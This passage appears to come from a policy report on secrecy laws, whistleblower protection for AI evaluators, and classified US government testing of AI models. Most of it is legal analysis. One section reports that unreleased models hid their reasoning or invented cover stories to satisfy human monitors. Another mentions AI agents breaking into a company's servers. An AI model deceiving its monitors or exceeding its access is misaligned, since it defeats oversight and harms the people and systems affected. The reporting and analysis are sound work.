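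Better official figures would only partly show how well a rule deters leaks. A federal law, set out in FindLaw's *Semiannual reports on investigations of unauthorized disclosures of classified information*, requires reports on leak referrals to state whether the Justice Department has traced the leak and whether anyone faces charges. Such reports could show how often investigators succeed, but not how many leaks no agency noticed or how many people considered leaking and decided against it.

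The American record also does not allow a comparison of the two kinds of rule, because most press cases fall under section 793, which mixes them. Australia has both kinds of offence and would be a better place to look, but there were no prosecutions to study by mid-2024. Prosecutors told the Australian Law Reform Commission that damage was hard to prove at trial, but this affects deterrence only if people who are tempted to leak expect it too. The British proposal to base liability on what a leaker knew about the likely damage has an advantage here, because a threat of punishment can influence a decision only through what the person knows at the time.

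### Lawful warnings that people withhold

Fear of punishment can also silence people who would break no law by speaking, which lawyers call a chilling effect. Suppose an evaluator could lawfully warn hospitals about a model and would personally gain 2 by doing so. If the evaluator wrongly believes there is a 3% chance of a punishment that would mean a loss of 100, the expected loss is 3, which is more than the gain, so the evaluator doesn't warn them. Such mistaken silence is likely because most of the benefit of a warning goes to other people, while the risk falls on the person who gives it.

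An evaluator who works only with unclassified results probably has more to fear from a harm-based offence than from one based on classification. Disclosing an unmarked file is safe under a classification rule, but under a harm test the evaluator has to worry that a prosecutor will later find an expert to say the scores or the test design helped an attacker. Disclosing only the conclusion is safer, but a cautious evaluator may withhold that too.

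The category-based rule is likely to be worse for evaluators with security clearances. If they have seen a classified report on a model, they may avoid discussing even the developer's published results on it, because a listener might take an innocent remark as confirmation. The rule also directly bans revealing anything marked Secret, which keeps further warnings from the public. If most serious testing moves into classified settings, the category-based rule will probably suppress more useful speech overall than the harm-based rule.

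In the United States, it has become less certain that people can safely disclose unmarked information. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that new Justice Department guidelines extended possible prosecutions beyond leaks of classified material, and that the FBI had begun using polygraph tests to find leakers. According to Gosztola, other agencies used polygraph tests even when the information was unclassified. The Intercept (2021) pointed out that an investigation can damage a federal employee's career even without a charge. A sound legal defence or an acquittal therefore offers limited protection.

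A harmless disclosure can still lead to an investigation. The Intercept (2025) described an investigation into the leak of an intelligence document that undermined the administration's claims about a Venezuelan gang. The government had since released the document, and a campaigner said that the intelligence director's office had given no damage assessment. Under a harm-based rule, investigators would have had a strong reason to drop the case.

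Axios' *Trump admin crackdown on journalists' sources "chilling," press groups say* (2026) reports that press organisations believe such crackdowns frighten sources. Those organisations campaign against leak prosecutions, and sources who stay silent are as hard to count as undetected leakers. But the Australian media's complaints came before any prosecution, which suggests that fear can depend more on what a law seems to allow than on how often prosecutors use it.

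### Newspapers, competitors and foreign states

People leak to newspapers for many reasons. Pozen draws on a list by Stephen Hess, a scholar of government and the press, that includes self-importance, goodwill with a reporter, influence over policy, grudges and the wish to expose abuse. Someone who wants to expose a danger can often do so by sharing only the conclusion, so a harm-based rule gives that person a lawful way to speak and a reason to leave out the attack. The rule offers less to someone who wants to embarrass an employer as badly as possible.

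Editors are a further safeguard. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice Byron White thought a responsible press might choose never to publish the most sensitive material, partly because of the risk of prosecution. A newspaper that received the working attack could report its existence without printing the attack itself.

An engineer who passes test methods to a competitor is more likely to want money or a better job. If the benefit is 50, neither an expected penalty of 10 nor one of 6 will deter them. Government classification usually won't cover a company's own files, and a harm test based on public safety may not cover the leak either, since the competitor might just use the methods to make its own model safer. The threat of being fired and sued by the employer will often matter more.

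The harm test is much easier for prosecutors to meet when the leak goes to a foreign state. Under section 793, potential advantage to a foreign nation is enough, and a state that pays for a working attack presumably expects an advantage. The chance of conviction should therefore be similar under both rules. Finding the leaker is the harder task, because the buyer keeps the purchase secret and no published article alerts investigators. A Secret marking may even help the seller by showing the buyer which files are valuable. Strict limits on who can open the working attack would probably do more to prevent this kind of leak than changing what prosecutors have to prove.

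## What each rule means for whistleblowers

Whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing people for certain reports of wrongdoing or danger, called protected disclosures. These laws can protect a warning that a secrecy rule would otherwise suppress. But most make exceptions for secrets, and how much a whistleblower may say depends on what triggers the exception.

Harm also has a different meaning in these laws. It is the damage that may follow if nobody acts on the information, whereas a harm-based secrecy rule is about the damage that releasing it would do. A finding can carry a high risk of both. The more dangerous the capability in the example report, the more reason there is both to warn someone about it and to keep the working attack secret.

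### What US federal employees may tell the public

The main American statute, section 2302(b)(8) of title 5 of the U.S. Code, protects most civilian federal employees who disclose information that they reasonably believe shows lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", among other things. They may tell anyone, including a newspaper, but the statute does not protect a public disclosure if it is "specifically prohibited by law" or if an executive order specifically requires officials to keep the information secret for national defence or foreign affairs reasons.

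The second exception covers classified information and works like a category-based rule. An employee who gives a newspaper only the conclusion of a Secret report loses protection, even if that conclusion would help no attacker. The employee could argue that the marking was improper and the order therefore never required secrecy, but would risk their career on that argument. An employee who published an unclassified working attack to prove how dangerous a model was might keep the protection, because protection under the statute does not depend on the harm the disclosure did.

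The danger must be substantial and specific. Teresa Chambers, chief of the U.S. Park Police, told The Washington Post in 2003 that staff shortages had left a busy parkway with two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four, and that accidents had increased. Her employer fired her. A federal appeals court said to consider how likely the harm is, how soon it may happen and how bad it would be. She won her job back in 2011. An AI tester could easily show that a cyberattack on a hospital would be bad, but likelihood and timing are harder to show. A general fear about future models would probably fail on both.

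The statute covers dismissal, demotion and other employment decisions. It does not give anyone immunity from prosecution.

### A label that did not remove protection

The leading case on the first exception concerns Robert MacLean, an air marshal, or armed officer who travels on passenger flights to stop hijackings. It involved no classified document and, in the end, no dispute about harm. In July 2003 his agency, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), warned marshals of a possible hijacking plot. A few days later it sent them a text message cancelling overnight missions from Las Vegas. A supervisor told MacLean that this was to save money on hotels, and someone in the inspector general's office told him that nothing could be done. He then told a reporter. Members of Congress protested, and within 24 hours the TSA had put the marshals back on the flights.

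When the TSA later discovered that MacLean was the source, it fired him for revealing "sensitive security information", a category set out in its own regulations. The Supreme Court ruled for him 7–2 in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015). Congress had written "law, rule, or regulation" elsewhere in the whistleblower statute but only "law" in the exception to its protection, so a regulation could not take that protection away.

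The government's other argument relied on the statute behind the regulations. Congress had told the TSA to prohibit disclosures that the agency decided would be detrimental to transport security. The Court held that this statute did not itself prohibit anything, since it left the TSA to decide what to keep secret.

The TSA's rule was formally based on harm, and the harm was plausible because hijackers could learn from the news story that some flights had no marshals. The Court took that concern seriously but thought Congress or the President should address it. The outcome depended on who had made the secrecy rule. If a government department created a label such as "sensitive model information" by regulation, its AI testers could still warn the public of a danger and keep their whistleblower protection. They would lose it if the President ordered the same results kept secret on national defence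 grounds.

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal a company's trade secrets without legal authority, and it probably counts as the kind of specific prohibition that removes whistleblower protection. A government tester who publishes a developer's confidential test methods could therefore lose protection even if nothing is classified. The tester's conclusion, without the methods, looks much less like a trade secret.

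### Channels for classified information

Federal employees can still report classified information inside the government. Neither exception applies when they report to their agency's inspector general (its internal watchdog), an official designated by the agency head, or the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that handles federal whistleblowing. They may also tell Congress, but any classified information they share must have been classified by an agency outside the intelligence community and must not reveal intelligence sources or methods.

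If the Special Counsel finds that a report is substantially likely to be right, the head of the agency concerned must investigate and normally has 60 days to reply. The Special Counsel then sends the results to the President and Congress. This gets the report to people with power, but the agency investigates itself, and an AI finding can be out of date before the 60 days are up.

Separate laws cover employees of the intelligence agencies. They can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The agency head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. An urgent concern has to involve an intelligence activity, and that requirement can keep a complaint from reaching Congress. In 2019 an inspector general judged a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent. The acting intelligence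 director held it back for weeks after Justice Department lawyers advised that its subject was not an intelligence activity. An agency could make the same argument about a safety test failed by a private company's model. So it matters a good deal to AI testers whether their institute belongs to an intelligence agency or to an ordinary department.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

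Staff at private companies are in a weaker position because no general federal law protects them when they report a danger, and their contracts often forbid them to discuss their work. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, even though this put nearly $2m of his vested shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

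A promise of this kind is cruder than either type of secrecy rule because it can cover a remark that reveals nothing confidential and harms only the company's reputation.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws offered little protection because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to drop agreements that banned criticism, to tolerate open criticism, and to set up an anonymous way for staff to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who made risk-related confidential information public after other processes had failed. They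 accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, which would leave staff little excuse for publishing a working attack.

A second dispute followed in July, when insiders said that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before taking concerns to regulators, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* OpenAI denied ever trying to prevent such reports, and published its whistleblowing policy that October. Transformer found that the policy offered few specific guarantees. It also pointed out that reports went through OpenAI's legal team, which would have to defend the company if a complaint led to a dispute.

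### California and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from silencing or punishing certain employees who report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern.

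The protection is narrow in two ways. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who comes across a bad result in another team's folder may not qualify. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". The Act defines that as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1bn of property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Transformer notes that SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, defined employees more broadly and set a lower threshold for protected information.

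Under the catastrophe threshold, the evaluator must estimate how much damage a successful attack could do. "Reasonable cause to believe" allows for honest mistakes, but a nervous employee may not want to test its limits. It will often be easier to report that the developer has broken its own published safety plan, which the Act requires large developers to follow.

The European Union's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. It protects many more people than SB 53 does, including contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders and job applicants. It also protects people who go to the press if they have reported to the authorities and nobody has taken appropriate action in time, normally three months. They don't have to report first if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that the authorities would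 not deal with the breach.

The directive covers breaches of law, however, and a dangerous test result is not a breach. An evaluator would need to connect the result to a duty under the AI Act, such as the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, which applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. This may be hard if the company has not yet put the model on the European market. The directive also leaves national rules on classified information untouched, so a classification marking can defeat an otherwise sound claim.

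### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced a federal bill with senators from both parties in May 2025. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report either of two things:

- An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology.
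- An "AI violation" is a breach of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

The last part of that definition closely fits ignored test results. Under the bill, an evaluator would only have to show that managers knew of a substantial danger and did not respond appropriately, even if releasing the dangerous model was legal. A mistaken report would also qualify if the evaluator's belief was reasonable. Sayidali and colleagues regard this as the bill's defining strength, and they note that "substantial and specific danger" has been a test in federal whistleblower law for decades. That test is also easier to meet than California's catastrophe threshold.

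The protected recipients are regulators, law enforcement agencies, the Attorney General, members and committees of Congress, and people inside the company with power to act. A whistleblower who suffers retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The remedies include reinstatement and double back pay. No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not force the dispute into private arbitration first.

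The list does not include the press. If the bill had been law in 2024, it would have protected Kokotajlo if he took his concerns to a regulator, but not if he criticised OpenAI in public, which the exit agreement forbade.

The bill doesn't mention classified information either. It protects only a "lawful act", so the ordinary secrecy rules limit what it covers. An engineer who gave a Secret government assessment to an official without the right clearance would be acting unlawfully and would probably get no protection. The position is less clear if the engineer gave it to a member of Congress, because the bill neither authorises such disclosures nor sets out a secure way to make them. This gap will matter more as more testing moves into classified settings. Congress could fill it by naming officials who may receive classified AI findings from company staff.

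Sayidali and colleagues, who support the bill, also argue that it does not yet address all the pressures that keep AI staff quiet, and want Congress to borrow from other federal whistleblower laws. They point to finance, where regulators wrote rules after the 2008 crisis against the tactics companies used to buy silence. Financial whistleblowers can also earn rewards, whereas the AI bill offers none, as Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains. A reward would help someone who expects never to work in the industry again, though it might also attract weak claims.

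The table compares the four laws.

| Law | Whom it protects | What the report must concern | Does it protect going to the press? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal employee statute | Most civilian federal employees | Lawbreaking, serious misconduct, or a substantial and specific danger | Yes, unless the information is classified or a statute forbids disclosure |
| California's SB 53 | Developers' employees who work on risk | A catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act | No |
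| EU directive | Workers, contractors and others with a work connection | A breach of EU law, including the AI Act | Yes, if official channels fail or the danger is imminent, but not for classified information |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees and contractors | A security lapse, a breach of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | No |

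In late September 2026 Grassley tried and failed to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November. In June, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still circulating proposals for the defence bill that month. If neither the bill nor the amendment passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to start again in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers. Democrats helped to sponsor the bill, so the change of majority won't necessarily hurt it.

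Other proposals overlap with Grassley's. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) announced a bill to protect people who expose wrongdoing at any company the Federal Trade Commission oversees. Anthropic has circulated a draft AI safety bill that would also protect whistleblowers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

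### Staff who spoke to Axios

Some AI company employees have gone to the press without waiting for Congress. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published on 24 November 2026, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. According to these sources, many employees no longer believed that the most powerful internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult, and sometimes impossible, to contain or control. Some had hidden their reasoning or made up a cover story to satisfy human monitors. Employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

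OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold models back even if that hurt the company.

Almost everything in the published account is at the level of layer A in the example report. It contains conclusions and fears, but no scores, test designs or methods for getting around a safeguard. A harm-based rule about public safety would restrict little of it, while a company rule covering "all results of capability tests" would probably forbid most of it.

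Neither SB 53 nor the proposed federal law would protect these employees for talking to Axios. Their main protection is anonymity, but it means readers can't tell how many of the sources had seen the tests themselves or how a model came to be "impossible" to control.

A hearing in Congress could avoid both problems. Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Members could question the witnesses about the test conditions, in a closed session if necessary. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would forbid the witnesses' employers from retaliating, which is a practical reason to pass it before such a hearing.

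### When a court weighs the benefit

A whistleblower law governs what an employer may do, while a public interest defence lets someone charged with a crime argue that the public good of a disclosure outweighed its harm. Section 793, the main American leak offence, has no such defence.

Canada has a public interest defence for intelligence staff and others whom the law binds permanently to secrecy. It is in the Foreign Interference and Security of Information Act, called the Security of Information Act until 2024. The accused must have acted to reveal a crime that someone was committing, or was about to commit, in the course of government duties. The court then weighs the public interest in disclosure against the public interest in secrecy, considering how serious the crime was, how much harm the disclosure risked, whether the accused tried reasonable alternatives and whether they revealed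 more than necessary. Normally, the accused must first have told a senior official and then an independent review agency, and got no response within a reasonable time. They can skip those steps if disclosure is necessary to prevent death or grievous bodily harm.

The condition about revealing no more than necessary suits AI findings well, because a whistleblower can meet it by leaking the conclusion and leaving out the attack. The condition about crime does not suit them, because government managers who ignored a failed safety test might have been reckless without committing any offence. The defence would then be unavailable however great the danger.

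Britain's Official Secrets Act has no public interest defence. David Shayler, a former officer of the security service MI5, gave documents to a newspaper in 1997 and wanted to argue that he had exposed wrongdoing. In *R v Shayler* (2002) the House of Lords, then the highest court, refused to allow this defence. It held that the Act's ban on disclosure was compatible with freedom of expression because the ban was not absolute. Shayler could have taken his concerns to several senior officials or asked for permission to publish, and a court could have reviewed a refusal. He received a six-month sentence. The court's reasoning depends on those channels working, and a former officer whose requests get no useful answer for months has little practical freedom to speak.

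For officials outside the intelligence services, Britain's harm test provides some of the protection that a public interest defence would. It also affects their rights at work, because British employment law removes whistleblower protection from anyone who commits an offence by making the disclosure. If an AISI tester tells a newspaper only that a model can attack company networks, and this does no damage, the tester may have committed no offence and could then still claim protection. If disclosing anything marked Secret were an offence, a tester who disclosed a finding with that marking would automatically lose that claim.

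The European Court of Human Rights has gone furthest in weighing harm against benefit. Raphaël Halet, an employee of the accountancy firm PwC in Luxembourg, gave a journalist 16 documents about multinational companies' tax affairs. PwC dismissed him, and a court fined him €1,000. In *Halet v Luxembourg* (2023), the European court ruled by 12 votes to 5 that the conviction had violated his freedom of expression. It considered whether other channels were available, whether the information was authentic and whether he acted in good faith, as well as the public interest in the information, the harm the disclosure did and the severity of the penalty.

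The court accepted that the public can have an interest in conduct that is legal but open to criticism, which helps an AI evaluator whose managers have broken no law. It also required judges to consider harm to clients and the public as well as to the employer. Halet disclosed a private firm's secrets, though, and a court might give a government more latitude over a classified weapons test.

A group of 22 organisations and academic centres wrote a fuller standard in 2013, the *Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information*, usually called the Tshwane Principles after the South African city where they finished it. The principles would protect officials who reveal certain kinds of wrongdoing, including dangers to public health and safety, even if the information is classified. Before going public, an official should normally have reported the matter to an internal or independent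 body, unless there is a serious and imminent danger to life or health. The official should reveal only what is reasonably necessary and must reasonably believe that the public interest outweighs the harm. The principles bind no government, but they show how a rule might combine classification and harm, using the marking to decide where an official should go first and the balance of harms to decide whether the official may then go public.

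### What the discloser can't see

The main objection to all these balancing tests, which also applies to harm-based offences, is that the person disclosing sees only part of the harm. A tester who discloses an attack may not know that an intelligence agency is watching a criminal group that uses it. If each employee in an organisation can decide alone, the least cautious one will determine what becomes public. The objection is strong when someone discloses raw documents, especially large collections they have not read.

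The objection that whistleblowers can't foresee every harm is weaker when they disclose only a short conclusion, which leaves less room for unknown harm. The people who keep a finding secret don't see everything either. The official who classifies it has no duty to consider what a hospital could do with a warning, and a manager with a launch date to meet may not want to know. MacLean could not have known all of the TSA's plans, but the people who knew more had left a security gap open. His disclosure briefly revealed it to hijackers, but also got it closed within a day.

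A law can allow for whistleblowers' limited view without silencing them all. It can require them to go first to someone with fuller access, such as an inspector general or regulator, and then make protection depend on whether their belief about the harm was reasonable given what they knew. If the official tells them about a danger they had missed, they can no longer reasonably ignore it. If no one replies, they have at least given people who know more a chance to object.

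### One ignored test result

Suppose an American evaluator writes the example report, and managers read it and decide to release the model without further safeguards. The evaluator's lawful options depend on the employer and on the status of the report.

If the report is unmarked, a tester at an ordinary government department has the most freedom. The tester can go to the inspector general or Congress, or tell a newspaper that the model can attack company networks and that managers ignored the result. The Trade Secrets Act is a reason to leave out any technical information from the developer. The missing label changes little for a company employee, because employment contracts usually make unpublished work confidential even without one.

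If the report is company confidential, an employee in California whose job involves risk can raise it with a manager, use the anonymous channel, and go to the attorney general or a federal authority. The recipient will need the scores and the test design to check the claim, but probably not the working attack. If the employee suspects that the company has broken the law, federal trade secrets law gives immunity for telling a government official or a lawyer in confidence. That immunity doesn't cover reports of a danger that involves no violation of the law. An employee who goes to the press risks dismissal and a contract claim.

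SB 53 covers only employees, so outside evaluators have less protection. If the work is under a federal contract, separate statutes protect some reports to inspectors general and Congress. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to ensure that this protection applies when a federal employee orders the retaliation, according to congress.wiki's *Record* (2026). Without a federal contract, an evaluator's protection depends largely on the non-disclosure agreement, so the evaluator should negotiate an exception for reports to regulators before starting work. Anthropic's draft bill, as Baker Botts describe it, would require registered evaluators to tell the Commerce Department about certain imminent risks within 72 hours, so they would no longer have to choose between honoring the contract and reporting those risks.

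If the report is classified, none of them may take it to the press. A government tester can use the channels described above and challenge the marking, but must keep quiet while the challenge is pending. A company employee with a clearance must find a recipient who may lawfully see the report, and the proposed federal law would not provide one. If an unclassified file records the same result from the developer's own tests, the employee can report that file under the rules for company information, as long as they say nothing about the government's version.

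## Classified testing of AI models in the United States and public oversight

Until the middle of 2026, CAISI tested AI models and published some of what it found. On 2 June President Trump ordered agencies to set up a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities, and a week later the press reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. By August the White House had finished a framework for reviewing new models before release, which it showed only to selected companies. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to see it. The government refused in October on several grounds, including classification.

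### What Executive Order 14409 classifies

Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), is usually called Executive Order 14409. It uses the word "classified" only once, in an instruction to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring AI models' advanced cyber capabilities, and does not apply that label to the rest of the testing scheme.

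| Part of the scheme | What the order provides |
|---|---|
| Cyber benchmarking | The process is classified |
| Threshold for a "covered frontier model" | Officials set it through the classified process |
| Assessments of models | Agencies share them with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Government access to a covered model | Voluntary, for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, under nondisclosure terms |
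| Choice of trusted partners | Developers and the government make it together |

A frontier model is "covered" if the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides that its cyber skills pass the threshold. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Trusted partners are organisations that get a covered model early, partly so they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

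The results of a classified process are not necessarily all classified. Under Executive Order 13526, the general order on classification, an official must identify the damage that releasing a piece of information could do before classifying it. The NSA could classify its test tasks and methods, which correspond to the lower layers of the example report, and still let a developer announce that its model is a covered frontier model. The public would learn about as much from that announcement as from the example report's conclusion. Trump's order neither requires nor forbids such an announcement.

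The classified process also covers only cyber capabilities. The order does not call for secret tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or whether it evades human control.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned Congress that the order left "covered frontier model" undefined. It added that a voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part or if officials drew the criteria too narrowly. Outsiders can check for these gaps only if they know the criteria and which developers are participating.

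### When CAISI stopped publishing

News reports give seemingly different but compatible dates for the end of CAISI's publications. CAISI published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May. On 9 June, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the centre. Hsiao (2026) summarised the Journal's story the next day in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, writing that the administration had directed the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do.

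PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press article of 8 November, dates Congress's questions about the missing reports to August, but the questions began earlier, since one senator had written to the White House in June. The halt itself had happened by 9 June, probably after 1 May.

Testing work continued elsewhere in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a new programme, which NIST announced in July, for grading models' performance in selected areas. On 16 October CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, issued guidance on AI incidents. Such guidance can help an organisation after something has gone wrong, but it is no substitute for a test result that identifies which model to be careful with. In November the centre was still not publishing its research.

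The halt went further than Trump's order, which classifies one cyber process and does not mention CAISI. If the press reports are right, the halt covered capability reports in general. It would then have stopped even a report on a model that anyone can download and test, such as DeepSeek's, for which secrecy protects very little.

CAISSI was also in a weak position to resist. According to the article PBS News carried, its budget is $10m a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had lost two directors since April and had no permanent one. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared this would let officials alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and influence. That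 is possible, but neither would help readers outside the government unless the centre started publishing again.

### The framework that only companies saw

The government was meanwhile using its power over model releases in other ways. On 12 June, the Commerce Department's export control bureau gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). The directive led to a worldwide suspension of access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June. Around the same time, OpenAI agreed at the government's request to limit its new models to partners the government had vetted. These actions gave developers reason to wonder what would happen if they refused to join the "voluntary" review that summer.

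Officials finished the review framework by their 1 August deadline. Two days later, an unnamed White House official confirmed this to reporters but would not describe the contents. The fact that things are unclassified, the official said, "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Forlini (2026) reported that officials went through the framework with several technology companies in Washington on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details, leaving other companies, researchers and American allies to guess what the framework contained.

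CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies had to publish what a review found, or even whether a company had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to reveal that his company had submitted its Astra model and had found the process "productive". Customers still did not learn what the reviewers tested or whether they found anything wrong.

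### Reasons for the secrecy, and replies to them

The White House has argued that some aspects of the evaluations need to remain secret and that tests related to national security could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. This argument is persuasive for the test tasks themselves. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to score just under the threshold, and a foreign intelligence service could learn from them which attacks the NSA takes most seriously.

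A columnist at Semafor gave a different reason. He thought private companies knew much more about AI safety than the government did, and that the review mainly served to give the government a head start on what was coming. That could help with both attack and defence in cyberspace, and the government would want to keep it private anyway. He also suspected that officials had little to hide, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe.

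The intelligence argument supports secrecy for what the NSA learns about a model's attacks. It is a much weaker reason to hide the rules of the review, such as who picks the trusted partners. The government's head start can also harm others, because a hospital can't fix a software flaw that only the government knows about. The government accepts this to some extent, and in July it launched GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse that Trump's order had called for, where agencies and companies pool reports of software flaws and coordinate the fixes.

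Some of the critics were from the president's own party. Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House in a letter of 26 June 2026 to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He agreed that the NSA's expertise was critical and wanted the two bodies to work together. But he argued that published findings help later researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese systems. He also read Trump's order as letting the NSA director decide when to share assessments, though the director's "determination" could refer only to which models are covered.

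More than two dozen organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House in September to ask for the framework, Semafor reported. The leading signatories were Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology. They argued that more public debate would help the government keep its lead over China and that a lack of accountability would probably cost it the public's trust. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CBS News that the public had a right to know how the government interprets the law in this area. The coalition also made the commercial argument, as summarised by The Next Web, that the largest AI developers had seen the rules while smaller and open-source developers had to work without knowing them.

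Safe businesses also need predictable rules. Fortune (2026) reported that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand complained in a letter that AI companies faced "constantly changing dictates from the White House". Senate Democrats claimed that the uncertainty was pushing American firms towards cheaper Chinese models.

Both the columnist and the Associated Press compared AI reviews with car safety tests, whose results the government publishes. The comparison works well for a review's conclusions, which are the equivalent of a car's safety rating. But unlike a crash-test score, a detailed account of a successful cyberattack could help someone do harm by repeating the attack.

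Restricting only the dangerous information could satisfy most of these critics. A U.S. Senate letter of August 2026 requested an unclassified explanation of the administration's policy within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Protect Democracy told the court that it was not seeking the classified benchmarks or the threshold for coverage. It wanted the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of the participants, and the criteria for granting access to models.

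An example from industry suggests that this sort of openness is feasible. In August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on how its agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, about six weeks earlier. Outside evaluators published their own analysis the same day. The reports explained why safeguards had failed and what OpenAI planned to change. Protect Democracy pointed out that people working on those problems could not know whether the government's review tested for them.

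### How freedom of information law uses both triggers

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a federal agency's records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. If the requester sues, the judge considers the refusal afresh, reads the exemptions narrowly and requires the agency to justify any it claims, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in one case. In principle, then, an official can't refuse a request merely because the government would rather not publish the records.

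Some exemptions depend on the category of the information, and others also depend on whether release would cause harm. Congress added a general harm test in 2016. An agency may now withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits release. The table shows how that test affects the four exemptions in the Protect Democracy case.

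| Exemption | What it covers | Role of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Properly classified records | The classifying official must already have expected damage |
| 3 | Records that another statute requires or allows agencies to withhold | None; Congress exempted it from the 2016 test |
| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential business information | The 2016 test applies, but judges disagree about how much it demands |
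| 5 | Privileged internal advice | The agency must explain how release would harm frank advice |

Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act once protected any record marked classified, but it is now closer to a test of harm. In *EPA v. Mink* (1973), Congresswoman Patsy Mink and others sought reports on a planned underground nuclear test in Alaska. The Supreme Court held that judges could check whether an official had classified the documents, but not whether the classification was justified. Congress rewrote the exemption the following year, over President Ford's veto. Records must now be "in fact properly classified", and a judge may read them in private to check.

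In practice, judges seldom use that power against the government. They give substantial weight to officials' sworn statements about national security. The federal appeals court in Washington, whose rulings bind the judge in the Protect Democracy case, accepts a prediction of damage if it is "logical" or "plausible", as in *Larson v. Department of State* (2009). A judge who knows little about cyberattacks will probably find it plausible that publishing an NSA test could help an enemy. The same judge might find it plausible that publishing only the test's conclusion could help an enemy too, because officials can always argue that it creates an attention hazard.

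Courts have been stricter about Exemption 5. In *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. FBI* (2021), a case about FBI agents who posed as journalists, the same appeals court rejected general claims that disclosure would discourage frank discussion and required the agency to explain the harm from releasing the particular material. So an agency may have to justify withholding an unclassified test report more specifically than a classified one, even if the unclassified report contains the more dangerous details.

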